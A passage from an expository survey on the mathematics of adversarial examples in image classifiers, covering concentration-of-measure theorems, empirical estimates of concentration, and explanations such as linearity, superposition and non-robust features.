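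For pictures whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the relevant shape is the unit cube. The published formula for the cube has a misprint, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, corrected by going back to the proof. If *U* is the maximum density of the class, and its label again covers at most half the cube, then a random input is misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε with probability at least

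1 − *U* · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published version has exp(−2πε²). The correction raises the bound on the share of the cube farther than 1 from a set filling half of it from 0.03% to 0.7%. The theorem's general conclusion doesn't change, since the factor multiplying *U* is still only 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ at ε = 2. A change of length 2, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each color value by about 0.005, or a little over one brightness step.

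The density limit is very restrictive in high dimension because *U* grows quickly as a class becomes more concentrated. Uniform static has *U* = 1. If a class instead evenly fills a smaller cube with sides of 0.99, *U* is 0.99⁻ⁿ, or about 2.6 × 10¹³ for *n* = 3,072, and the theorem gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 3, or 0.054 per number. With sides of 0.5, the required change is about 0.47 per number, almost half the full brightness range.

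Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker result, that at least one input in the class has an adversarial example. It applies if the class has a volume of at least ½ exp(−πε²). If changes of length ε = √*n* are allowed, a class that contains a cube with sides of about 0.043 is large enough for large *n*, but a change of that length can turn an all-black picture white. For an average change of 0.03 per number, a 3,072-dimensional class would need as much volume as a cube with sides of about 0.997.

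#### Why the maximum norm is different

The cube theorem gives only a weak guarantee in the maximum norm, and no proof could give a strong one for every classifier. Consider a classifier that labels a picture "dark" if one particular pixel has a value below 0.5. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 0.03, the only vulnerable pictures are those in which that pixel is within 0.03 of the threshold. With uniform data, these make up 6% of each class, however many other pixels there are.

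Shafahi and colleagues give a sharper version of the bound, which guarantees more vulnerable inputs when each label covers a small part of the cube. Suppose 1,000 classes each evenly fill their own thousandth of the cube. For a maximum change of 0.03, the sharper bound guarantees that about 23% of inputs are vulnerable. For two classes that each fill half the cube, it guarantees 6%, the same figure as in the one-pixel example.

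A separate theorem covers attackers who change only a few numbers but can change those as much as they like. If the attacker may change *k* of the *n* numbers, a random input from the class is misclassified or vulnerable with probability at least 1 − 2*U* exp(−*k*²/*n*). With *U* = 1, about 200 changes are enough for almost every picture with 3,072 numbers, and about 1,400 for almost every picture with 150,528. As a share of the picture, the number of changes falls from 6.5% to 0.9%.

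#### Ways around the theorem

All these theorems prove that adversarial examples exist but don't provide a way to find them. Shafahi and colleagues note that the search could be computationally hard in practice. They also point out that a classifier could answer "don't know" over most of the cube, leaving only very small labelled regions. An attacker could still push pictures into the "don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful but wouldn't produce a false label.

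For data on a low-dimensional surface, where the density has no upper limit, Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel and applying the theorem to the noisy pictures. But this only spreads the data into a thin layer around the surface. The layer has a tiny volume, so *U* remains very large.

Another theorem in the same paper shows that more pixels alone don't make a classification problem harder to defend. Suppose someone enlarges every MNIST digit by replacing each pixel with a block of *b* × *b* identical pixels. An unavoidable attack of length ε on the original digits then corresponds to an unavoidable attack of length *b*ε on the enlarged ones. This is because any classifier for large digits also works for small digits if one enlarges them first, which multiplies the length of a change by *b*. In the other direction, a classifier for small digits works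 for large ones if one first averages each block, which divides the length of any change by at least *b*. Since the enlarged picture has *b*² times as many pixels, the average change per pixel is the same, so the fundamental limit doesn't depend on *b*.

### Classifiers that already make some errors

Some theorems use the error-region definition of an adversarial example, which is based on the distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier is wrong. These theorems apply only to classifiers that make at least a few errors.

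Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, studied an artificial problem. The inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Suppose the classifier is wrong on a fraction *e* of the inner sphere. They prove that the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

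Φ⁻¹(1 − *e*)/√*n*,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − *e*) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *e*.

The proof uses the fact that errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a single cap around one pole. In high dimension, nearly all of the sphere's surface is close to the equator, so even a cap with a small share of the surface reaches almost that far. With *n* = 500, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.104 above the equator, and a typical point is about that far from it. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million increases the distance only to 0.23. For comparison, two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

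Trained networks came close to this limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with an attack that could move points only along the sphere, so that the correct label never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. In another experiment, with 60 models of three designs, the distance to the nearest error was always close to the largest possible for the model's error rate.

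The theorem does not rule out a perfect classifier, and one is easy to write down for this problem. It measures the distance from the centre and puts the boundary at 1.15, so no change shorter than 0.15 can cause an error. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for the two spheres, by comparing the distances between data points. Two points on the same sphere tend to be about √2 times its radius apart, so these distances are clearly larger on the outer sphere. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, to a perfect solution using unlimited data. When they trained the same design on only a million points, 325 of the 500 numbers that determine the ellipsoid's shape ended up outside the range needed for perfect accuracy. This network had adversarial examples, although its estimated error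 rate was only about 10⁻²⁰ because the deviations largely cancelled out on a typical input.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a similar result for any data that show concentration of measure. Take any set that holds at least half the data, and widen it to include every point within distance *b*. Let α(*b*) be the largest share of the data that can remain outside. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(*b*₁), widening the set of misclassified inputs by *b*₁ makes it cover more than half the data. Widening it by a further *b*₂ leaves at most α(*b*₂) outside. An attacker who can move inputs by *b*₁ + *b*₂ can therefore cause an error on all but at most a fraction α(*b*₂) of them.

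On spheres and many other spaces scaled to a fixed size, α(*b*) is at most *k*₁ exp(−*k*₂*b*²*n*) for some constants *k*₁ and *k*₂. To turn an error rate of *e* into one of at least 1 − γ, the attacker then needs only slightly more than

(√ln(*k*₁/*e*) + √ln(*k*₁/γ)) / √(*k*₂*n*).

The printed theorem puts both logarithms under a single root, but the proof requires a separate root for each. For uniform data on a 3,072-dimensional sphere and a classifier with a 1% error rate, a change of about 0.104 is enough to cause an error on 99% of inputs. If the error rate is one in a million, a change of 0.145 is enough.

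This approach also works for data without a Euclidean distance. Suppose each input is a list of *n* entries, drawn independently from any distributions, and distance is the number of entries that differ. For *n* = 10,000 and an error rate of 1%, changing at most 304 entries, about 3% of the list, is enough to cause an error on 99% of inputs. The number of changes needed grows as √*n*, so it becomes a smaller share of the list as *n* increases. Independence is a strong assumption for pictures, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

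Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the "error" in their proof can be any undesired event with enough probability, such as the classifier giving a particular label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used a related argument in 2026 to study targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the classifier should give. They show that, under mild assumptions about the sizes of the label regions, targeting adds only a limited amount to the distance the input must move, and this amount becomes negligible as the dimension grows. On the 3,072-dimensional sphere, if a region covers 0.1% of the surface, widening it by about 0.065 is enough to make it cover half. Like the other theorems, this one depends on assumptions about the data that real pictures may not satisfy.

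### Data from a smooth generator

Real pictures don't fill the cube evenly, but a generator might produce them from a simpler distribution. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generator turns random lists of numbers into data. The basic argument is simplest with two equally common labels. Let the generator's input be a list of *d* independent standard normal numbers, and suppose that moving this list by a distance *t* changes the picture by at most *Lt*, where *L* is a constant.

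The two labels divide the space of lists into two halves of equal probability. By the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, a half bounded by a flat plane gains the least probability when widened. So at most 4.6% of lists are more than 2 away from the other label, and at most 0.3% are more than 3 away. At least 95.4% of pictures therefore have an adversarial example within 2*L*. *d* doesn't appear in the bound. If *d* is 100, two random lists are typically 14 apart, so a step of 2 is comparatively short.

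The generator can produce these adversarial examples itself, so they are possible data and not just noisy versions of real pictures. But whether 2*L* is a small change depends on the generator. A generator that switches abruptly from cats to dogs has a large *L*, which makes the guarantee too weak to be of interest. If the generator changes a cat into a dog gradually, some pictures in between have no clear label, and a change of answer among them needn't be a mistake. A reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper was published, questioned whether labelling every point of a smooth generator was an appropriate task for a classifier. The reviewer also found the conclusions about dimension unclear or possibly incorrect, but judged the paper a significant contribution. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that some perturbations transfer well between classifiers with low error rates.

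### Classes that lie close together

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) takes another approach, starting from the distance between two classes. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are at most 2ε apart. The picture halfway between them is within ε of both, and a classifier can give it only one label, so an attacker can make the classifier fail on at least one of the two originals. If a share *s* of all cats can be paired with an equal share of dogs in this way, and the two classes are equally common, every classifier has an error rate of at least *s*/2 under attack. Finding the pairing with the largest *s* is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

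For example, suppose both classes have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 4 apart. Without an attack, the best classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the centres and makes 2.3% errors. Now suppose an attacker can make changes of length 1. Shifting one class by 2 towards the other gives pairs of points exactly 2 apart and makes the two distributions overlap by 31.7%. Every classifier therefore has an error rate of at least 15.9% under attack, and the flat boundary achieves this minimum.

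These figures are the same in any number of dimensions, because only the distance between the centres matters. Adding dimensions makes the attack smaller relative to the typical distance between points. With 3,072 dimensions, two random members of the same class are about 78 apart, so a change of length 1 is about 1.3% of that distance. If each extra dimension also moved the centres farther apart, the classes would become easier to separate and the unavoidable error would fall.

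### What a robust classifier requires of the data

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set of exponentially small volume. The theorem assumes that the data lie in a ball of radius 1, far enough from its edge that the attacker's changes can't take them outside it.

The proof extends the shell argument to regions of any shape. Let *R* be the region where the classifier gives a certain label, and let *S* be the set of points in *R* that are safe against changes of length ε, so every point within ε of *S* also lies in *R*. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a basic result about the volumes of combined shapes, implies that widening *S* by ε increases the *n*-th root of its volume by at least ε times the *n*-th root of the unit ball's volume. *R* fits inside the unit ball, so *S* can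 fill at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball. For *n* = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.0043%, the same share as the inner ball in the shell argument. For *n* = 3,072 and ε = 0.06, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁸³.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Two classes can each occupy a tiny volume and lie so close together that a small change moves an input from one to the other. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the paper gives a sufficient condition that also requires the classes to be well separated. They estimated the volumes of real image classes and found them so small that the cube bound of Shafahi and colleagues did not guarantee adversarial examples at typical perturbation sizes.

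### What "unavoidable" means in each theorem

| Theorem | Main assumption about the data | Inputs affected | Classifiers covered | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyukin and colleagues | Limited density of one class inside a ball | At least a share ν − *C*(1 − ε/*r*)ⁿ of that class | Any with another answer within Δ of every point on the ball's surface | Euclidean, ε + Δ in feature space |
| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | Density at most *V* times uniform | Nearly all of a class whose label covers at most half the sphere, if *V* is moderate | All, including perfect ones | A few multiples of 1/√*n* on a sphere of radius 1 |
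| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | Density at most *U* | Nearly all of a class whose label covers at most half the cube, if *U* is moderate | All, including perfect ones | Euclidean, about 1 to 2; weak in the maximum norm |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | A typical input | Any with some errors | Euclidean, on average at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − *e*)/√*n* |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Concentration of measure | Nearly all | Any with enough errors | Any metric; order 1/√*n* on a sphere of radius 1 |
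| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator | Most, for a large enough change | All, including perfect ones | Depends on the generator's smoothness |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | Many inputs of two classes lie within 2ε of each other | At least one of each such pair | All | ε |

The theorems that cover every classifier also apply to a person who sorts pictures by eye. People can usually still recognise a photograph after every pixel has changed by 0.01. Suppose that for 90% of the photographs in a class, someone gives the right answer and would still give it after any change of that size. For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the cube theorem then implies that the maximum density of the class is at least 7 × 10²¹ times that of uniform static. In 150,528 dimensions, this requires very little clumping, since a class that evenly fills a cube with sides of 0.9996 is denser than that. Human vision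 is compatible with the theorem only because photographs violate its assumption of moderate density. A computer could in principle be as steady as a person on the same photographs without contradicting the theorem.

The theorems about classifiers with errors don't cover a perfect classifier, but they imply that robustness can improve only very slowly as the error rate falls. They also require the data to have concentration of measure, which a high-dimensional pixel space doesn't guarantee. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real data and concluded that it was not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, considers it unlikely that the sphere bound explains practical adversarial examples by itself.

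## Is high dimension the real cause in trained networks?

Every theorem proving that adversarial examples are unavoidable makes assumptions about the data. Tests of these assumptions show that photographs are much less concentrated than the evenly spread points in the theorems, so concentration of measure explains little of the fragility of trained networks. Researchers have proposed several other explanations for the rest, and dimension matters in most of them too.

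### The same digits with more pixels

Shafahi and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST digits at their original 28 by 28 pixels and on copies enlarged to 56 by 56 and 112 by 112. Enlarging the digits raises the number of inputs from 784 to 3,136 and 12,544 but adds no content, and by their theorem it doesn't change the best achievable robustness per pixel. But with ordinary training, the classifiers for enlarged digits were far easier to fool.

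The researchers then switched to adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures that an attack has altered. Each doubling of the picture's width now doubled the Euclidean length of the change needed to fool the classifier, so the change per pixel stayed the same. The extra fragility of the large digits had therefore come from the training method, not from a limit on all classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained classifiers were close to the theoretical limit. The doubling is consistent with that, but it would also occur if the classifiers fell equally far short of the limit at every size.

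They also compared the 56-by-56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of inputs (3,072) and the same number of classes (ten). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool with either kind of training, so the number of pixels can't explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to density. Neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in photographs than in enlarged digits, which suggests that the photograph classes are more spread out and that the theorems restrict them more. However, they did not measure the density, and CIFAR-10 is also harder to classify.

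### How concentrated are photographs?

If photographs were concentrated, a classifier that made errors on even a few percent of them would be vulnerable almost everywhere. Researchers can test whether photographs are concentrated by looking for a counterexample, a set that contains a given share of them and gains few more when expanded by the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. Each such set puts an upper limit on how much of a classifier's vulnerability concentration can make unavoidable.

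*Empirically Measuring Concentration* describes a search of this kind for the maximum norm. The method groups the most densely packed pictures into clusters, encloses each cluster in a box and treats everything outside the boxes as the classifier's errors. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 (eight brightness steps), one such set held 5.9% of the test pictures before widening and 18.1% afterwards. An adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues had an ordinary error rate of 12.7% and an error rate of 53.0% under attack. A larger set, chosen for a fair comparison with that network, grew only from 14.2% to 29.2%, so concentration can't account for the remaining 24 percentage points. The gap was much smaller on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, where the widened set held 8.3% of the pictures and the network's error rate under attack was 10.7%.

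The small gap on MNIST came from the search method. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a single flat cut and chose its direction from those in which the data vary most. They first tried both methods on artificial, normally distributed data in 784 dimensions, where theory gives the exact answer. In one test, where the best possible set grows from 50% to 84.13%, the flat cut's set grew to 84.18% and the boxes gave no useful estimate. On CIFAR-10, the flat cut's set grew from 5.2% to 6.3% at a budget of 8/255, and to 7.3% at twice that budget. On MNIST, it grew from 1.25% to 1.75% at a budget of 0.3. They conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

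Photographs differ greatly from random static in how much their average brightness varies. In static made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, high and low values largely cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of only 0.0052. Raising every number by 8/255 therefore raises the average by six standard deviations. If the darkest 5% of static pictures is widened to include every picture reachable by changing each number by at most 8/255, the set contains more than 99.99% of all static. In a photograph, the pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so the average varies more. If its standard deviation across photographs is 0.12, the same change raises the average by only a quarter of a standard deviation, and the darkest 5% grows to about 8%.

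An earlier measurement by Gilmer and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They found a hyperplane that separates 1% of MNIST digits from the rest and lies at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from the digits. For random noise images of the same size, a hyperplane that separates 1% of the images is only about 0.67 from a typical image.

These measurements show that the data permit a robust classifier with a few errors, but not that anyone can train one. The hypothetical classifier is right everywhere except in the chosen set, and Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any learning method could produce it. Zhang and Evans (2021) give a reason to doubt this in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. They prove that when two classes form overlapping normal clouds, the set that grows least lies on the far side of one cloud, well away from the other class. A sensible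 classifier would make no errors there, because its errors would gather near the boundary, where many inputs are close by.

To correct for this, Zhang and Evans restricted the search to sets of ambiguous pictures. They used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that records the labels that several people gave each picture. They define a picture's uncertainty as 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% of people say "cat", the official label, and 20% say "dog", the uncertainty is 0.5. Complete agreement gives 0 and a tie gives 1. The pictures that leading networks misclassified had much higher uncertainty than random ones. When the search allowed only sets with similarly high uncertainty, the estimated limit on robustness was much lower than before. Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous pictures explain more of the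 remaining vulnerability than concentration does. But they chose the required uncertainty to match the errors of existing networks, so their limit needn't apply to a future network that handles ambiguous pictures better.

### How far apart are the classes?

Even a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered pictures must fail under attack if many pictures of different classes lie within twice the attacker's budget of each other. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extends this argument to attacks that don't fit any distance, such as erasing pixels, and shows how to calculate the minimum number of errors for a finite collection of pictures. If the classes are cats and dogs, one connects each cat picture to every dog picture that the attacker could make indistinguishable from it, then picks as many connected pairs as possible without using any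 picture twice. Under attack, every classifier makes at least as many errors as there are pairs. Prescott and colleagues report that an earlier bound of this type was close to zero for image collections under the maximum norm.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured distances between pictures in common image collections and found that pictures of different classes were farther apart than twice the usual perturbation budgets in the maximum norm. A classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest picture in such a collection would therefore label all of those pictures correctly and be robust within those budgets around each one.

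A sample can be well separated even when the classes it came from are not, because high dimension makes almost any sample look separated. Suppose someone generates 50,000 pictures of random static, each with 3,072 numbers, and labels them by tossing a coin. Among more than a billion pairs, the closest two pictures still differ by about 0.9 in the maximum norm. The sample is well separated, but no classifier can predict the labels of new pictures better than chance. For photographs, the conclusion that the classes themselves are separate rests on additional evidence, mainly that people agree on the labels of most pictures and that networks predict the labels of new ones.

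If classes of photographs occupy tiny volumes and lie well apart, the result of Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) implies that a robust classifier exists. The result doesn't provide a way to train that classifier or an estimate of how many pictures training would require.

### Human vision as evidence

People still recognize what a photograph shows after small changes to it, which is the most familiar reason to think that photographs can be classified robustly. This also suggests that the classes are separated, because if a tiny change could turn a real photograph of a cat into a real photograph of a dog, people would disagree about both pictures.

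Comparing the accuracy of people and networks under attack favours people, however, because people also define the correct labels. When a large group agrees that an altered picture still shows a cat, the test counts "cat" as the correct answer, so the group can't be wrong. The group's answer could still have changed when the picture was altered, but it is stable.

A second difficulty is that nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe networks as far less robust than human vision, but add that researchers have established only that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. Perturbations designed to fool people might succeed.

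Two experiments give some support to that possibility. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018) found that people who saw pictures for less than a tenth of a second chose the wrong label more often when the pictures had been altered to fool a group of networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023) gave people as long as they liked to compare two altered versions of the same picture and say, for example, which looked more like a cat. They chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the changes were very small. But they were forced to choose between two nearly identical pictures, and they didn't mistake a vase for a cat, as a network might. Human vision therefore responds slightly to some of the same patterns as networks, but it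 is still strong evidence that much greater robustness is possible.

### Linearity and large gradients

If robust classification is possible, something about trained networks must explain why they don't achieve it. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the nearly linear way networks respond to their inputs. The success of their one-step attack supports this, since a single gradient would be a poor guide if the score curved sharply. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) also cites measurements showing that decision boundaries curve little near the data. But a linear classifier can have small weights, or weights that matter only for large, visible differences. Linearity therefore explains how small changes to an input add up, but not why trained networks have weights that make their combined effect so large.

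Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2018) offered a reason why higher dimension could make networks easier to attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks Increases with Input Dimension*. Before training, engineers usually give a unit with *n* inputs random weights of typical size 1/√*n*. Positive and negative contributions then mostly cancel, so ordinary scores stay moderate however large *n* is. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. Moving each input by ε then shifts the score by about 0.8ε√*n*, which is 44ε for a picture with 3,072 inputs and 310ε for one with 150,528. Overturning a score of 1.5 therefore requires moving each input by 0.034 in the smaller picture but only 0.0048 in the larger one, a little over one brightness step.

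This calculation fits the results for enlarged digits, where ordinary classifiers became easier to fool as the number of pixels grew. But it is about random weights, and training changes the weights. Adversarial training removed the effect for the enlarged digits, so ordinary training tends to produce large gradients in high dimension, but other training can overcome this.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

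Training adds some multiple of each picture to the weights of the first layer. If all the pictures vary in only 20 of 3,072 directions, the weights keep their random starting values in the other 3,052.

If a linear score starts with weights of typical size 1/√3,072, the leftover part of the weights, at right angles to all the training data, has a total length of about 1. Moving a picture along the leftover weights therefore shifts the score by about 1 per unit of distance. An attacker can flip the sign of a score of 1.5 by moving the picture a distance of 1.5, or about 0.027 for each of its 3,072 numbers. The score changes even though the training data don't vary in this direction. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a result of this type for two-layer networks.

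Here the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension causes the problem. If the data varied in all 3,072 directions, training would correct the weights in each of them. The theorem describes real photographs only roughly, because they lie on a curved sheet rather than a flat one and vary at least slightly in every direction. In the simple case, an easy remedy is weight decay, a common training rule that steadily shrinks all weights. It removes the leftover weights because no training picture restores them.

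Leftover random weights also don't explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks that start from different random weights have different leftovers, so a change to the input that exploits one network's leftovers should have almost no effect on the other. Since many adversarial examples do transfer, at least part of the vulnerability must come from something the networks learn.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

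Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks learn faint patterns that do predict the label but that people don't notice. An attacker can fool the network by changing only these patterns, which takes a very small change to the input.

A small model shows how such patterns could arise and why high dimension makes weak ones worth learning. Suppose each of 3,072 inputs has random noise of standard deviation 1 and a mean that is 0.03 above the overall mean in one class and 0.03 below it in the other. One input is nearly useless for telling the classes apart, but the average of all of them gives the right answer 95% of the time. An attacker who moves every input by 0.06 towards the other class reduces this to 5%. With only 30 inputs, the average would be right about 56% of the time, and a network would gain little by relying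 on it.

The main evidence is a relabelling experiment. The researchers altered training pictures slightly so that a trained network assigned them to a different class, then labelled them with that class. To a person, the whole collection looks mislabelled, since a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures. It classified them far better than chance. The new network could only have learned about cats from the tiny changes in pictures like the dog picture, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

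The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial changes are meaningless noise, but it does not show that each pattern is a separate property of real cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes instead that the changes activate a mixture of useful properties that the network represents in overlapping ways, and that a new network can learn from this mixture even though the combination never occurs in a natural picture.

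### Overlapping representations

A layer that outputs *m* numbers can represent many more than *m* concepts as nearly perpendicular directions, because a high-dimensional space contains a vast number of them. This is called superposition. Since the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, activating one concept slightly changes the readings of others. This interference is usually small because most concepts are absent from any given picture, but an attacker can activate many of them at once.

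The size of the effect depends on how many concepts the layer represents per dimension. Suppose *M* concepts have random directions in *m* dimensions, and an attacker changes every concept except the target by small amounts with a combined Euclidean length δ. Each of the other directions typically overlaps with the target's by about 1/√*m*, so well-chosen changes shift the target's reading by about δ√(*M*/*m*). With ten times as many concepts as dimensions, the shift is about 3.2δ, whereas changing the target concept itself by δ would shift its reading by only δ.

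Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task where they could control the crowding. Each input lists evidence for *k* classes, the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, and a linear network must pass all the information through *m* numbers. The correct answer can be worked out for any altered input, so an attack counts only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one. When *m* equalled *k*, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any size tried. When *m* was smaller than *k*, attacks succeeded, and for a fixed *m*, robust accuracy fell steadily as *k* increased. The network was linear in every case, so linearity alone did not make it vulnerable.

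In this model, the first layer multiplies the input by a matrix *W*, and the second reads off classes *j* and *k* along directions *w*ⱼ and *w*ₖ. The best attack from class *j* to class *k* therefore changes the input in proportion to *W*ᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ). This sets the sign and relative size of the change to every component of the input, including those that concern neither class. A standard gradient-based attack found nearly the same direction. The cosine between the two directions was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions.

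The same experiment suggests why an attack designed for one network can transfer to another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts and tried each network's attacks on the others. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their concepts differently and only 5% of attacks transferred, but 98% transferred when strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

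Evidence from real image networks is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network, and compared the overlaps between classes with how successful attacks affected classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of 2 numbers, but that layer reduced ordinary accuracy to 59%. With 10 numbers, one for each class, accuracy was 89% and the correlation only 0.16. In networks without a narrow layer, heavier weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the representation effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation also rose, from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations measure how well overlap predicts the form of an attack, not how easily the attack succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

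Gorton and Lewis tested whether overlap between stored properties makes networks vulnerable, and whether making networks robust reduces the overlap. They trained small networks to compress 100 properties into 20 numbers and reconstruct them, and varied how often each property was present. The rarer the properties, the more of them the networks stored in overlapping directions, and the more vulnerable the networks became, though vulnerability dropped when the networks stored properties in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the overlap. In one pair of networks, the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

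Nobody has a direct way to set or measure superposition in ResNet18, an ordinary photograph classifier. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that reconstruct a layer's output from a small number of concepts. The autoencoders were more accurate on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 than on ordinary ones, which is what we would expect if the robust networks had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other cause. But adversarial training changes many things about a network, and this experiment doesn't test whether reducing superposition would make ResNet18 more robust.

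### The inputs that a network assigns confidently to a class

Salvatore and colleagues start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it, following the network's gradient, until the network assigns it to a chosen class, such as cat, with more than 90% confidence. Thousands of these images form a sample of all the inputs that the network confidently classifies as cats.

To estimate how many dimensions a sample occupies, they use the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the sample along perpendicular directions, the ratio is

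(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of inputs occupies. If the variance is the same in ten directions and zero in all others, the ratio is 10. Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class have a ratio of about 10, but the inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigned to a class had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. On ImageNet, the ratio for such inputs exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. In tests of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions, pictures that fitted "a photo of a bedroom" occupied as many dimensions as pictures that fitted a string of random letters, and both looked like static.

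Salvatore and colleagues argue that if the "cat" region fills enough of the input space, every other picture must lie close to it. In a simplified model, the region is an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions in a space of *D* dimensions. Each missing dimension adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random picture, so the distance shrinks as *d* approaches *D*. With *D* = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, while changing every number in a picture by 8/255 moves it only 1.7. The model therefore shows the right trend but doesn't produce adversarial examples of the usual size.

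The researchers then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, and random static lay farther from their class regions. The ratio was about 250 for the most robust networks, still far above the 10 of real pictures. At the lowest ratios, some samples began to look like the classes the network assigned them. One network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses, with ratios of 80 to 140. Another, with a robust accuracy of 43%, had ratios above 1,300 and produced only noise.

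The correlation is clear, but it supports a causal account less strongly than it may appear to. Each sample begins as static, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a short adjustment is enough for the network to classify the sample with high confidence, the sample remains almost as varied as static and its participation ratio is automatically high. The ratio and the distance therefore partly measure the same thing. Adversarial training could also lower the ratio and raise robustness without one causing the other. The study does establish that networks are far from a limited, human-like concept of a cat, and that even the most robust ones have closed only part of the gap.

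### Too little data or too little computation

Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a model with two normally distributed classes to argue that too little training data can cause this failure.

Suppose each input consists of 3,072 numbers, and each number averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 3. A single example is enough to build a nearly perfect classifier, which multiplies a new input by the example, number by number, and adds up the products. If both come from the same class, the sum averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 550, so its sign almost always identifies the class correctly. But the example is mostly noise, and an attacker who can change each number by up to 0.5 can use that noise to lower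 the sum by about 3,900. The classifier then misclassifies about 93% of inputs. Averaging ten examples from the same class removes much of the noise, so the same attack lowers the sum by only about 1,750, and errors are again very rare.

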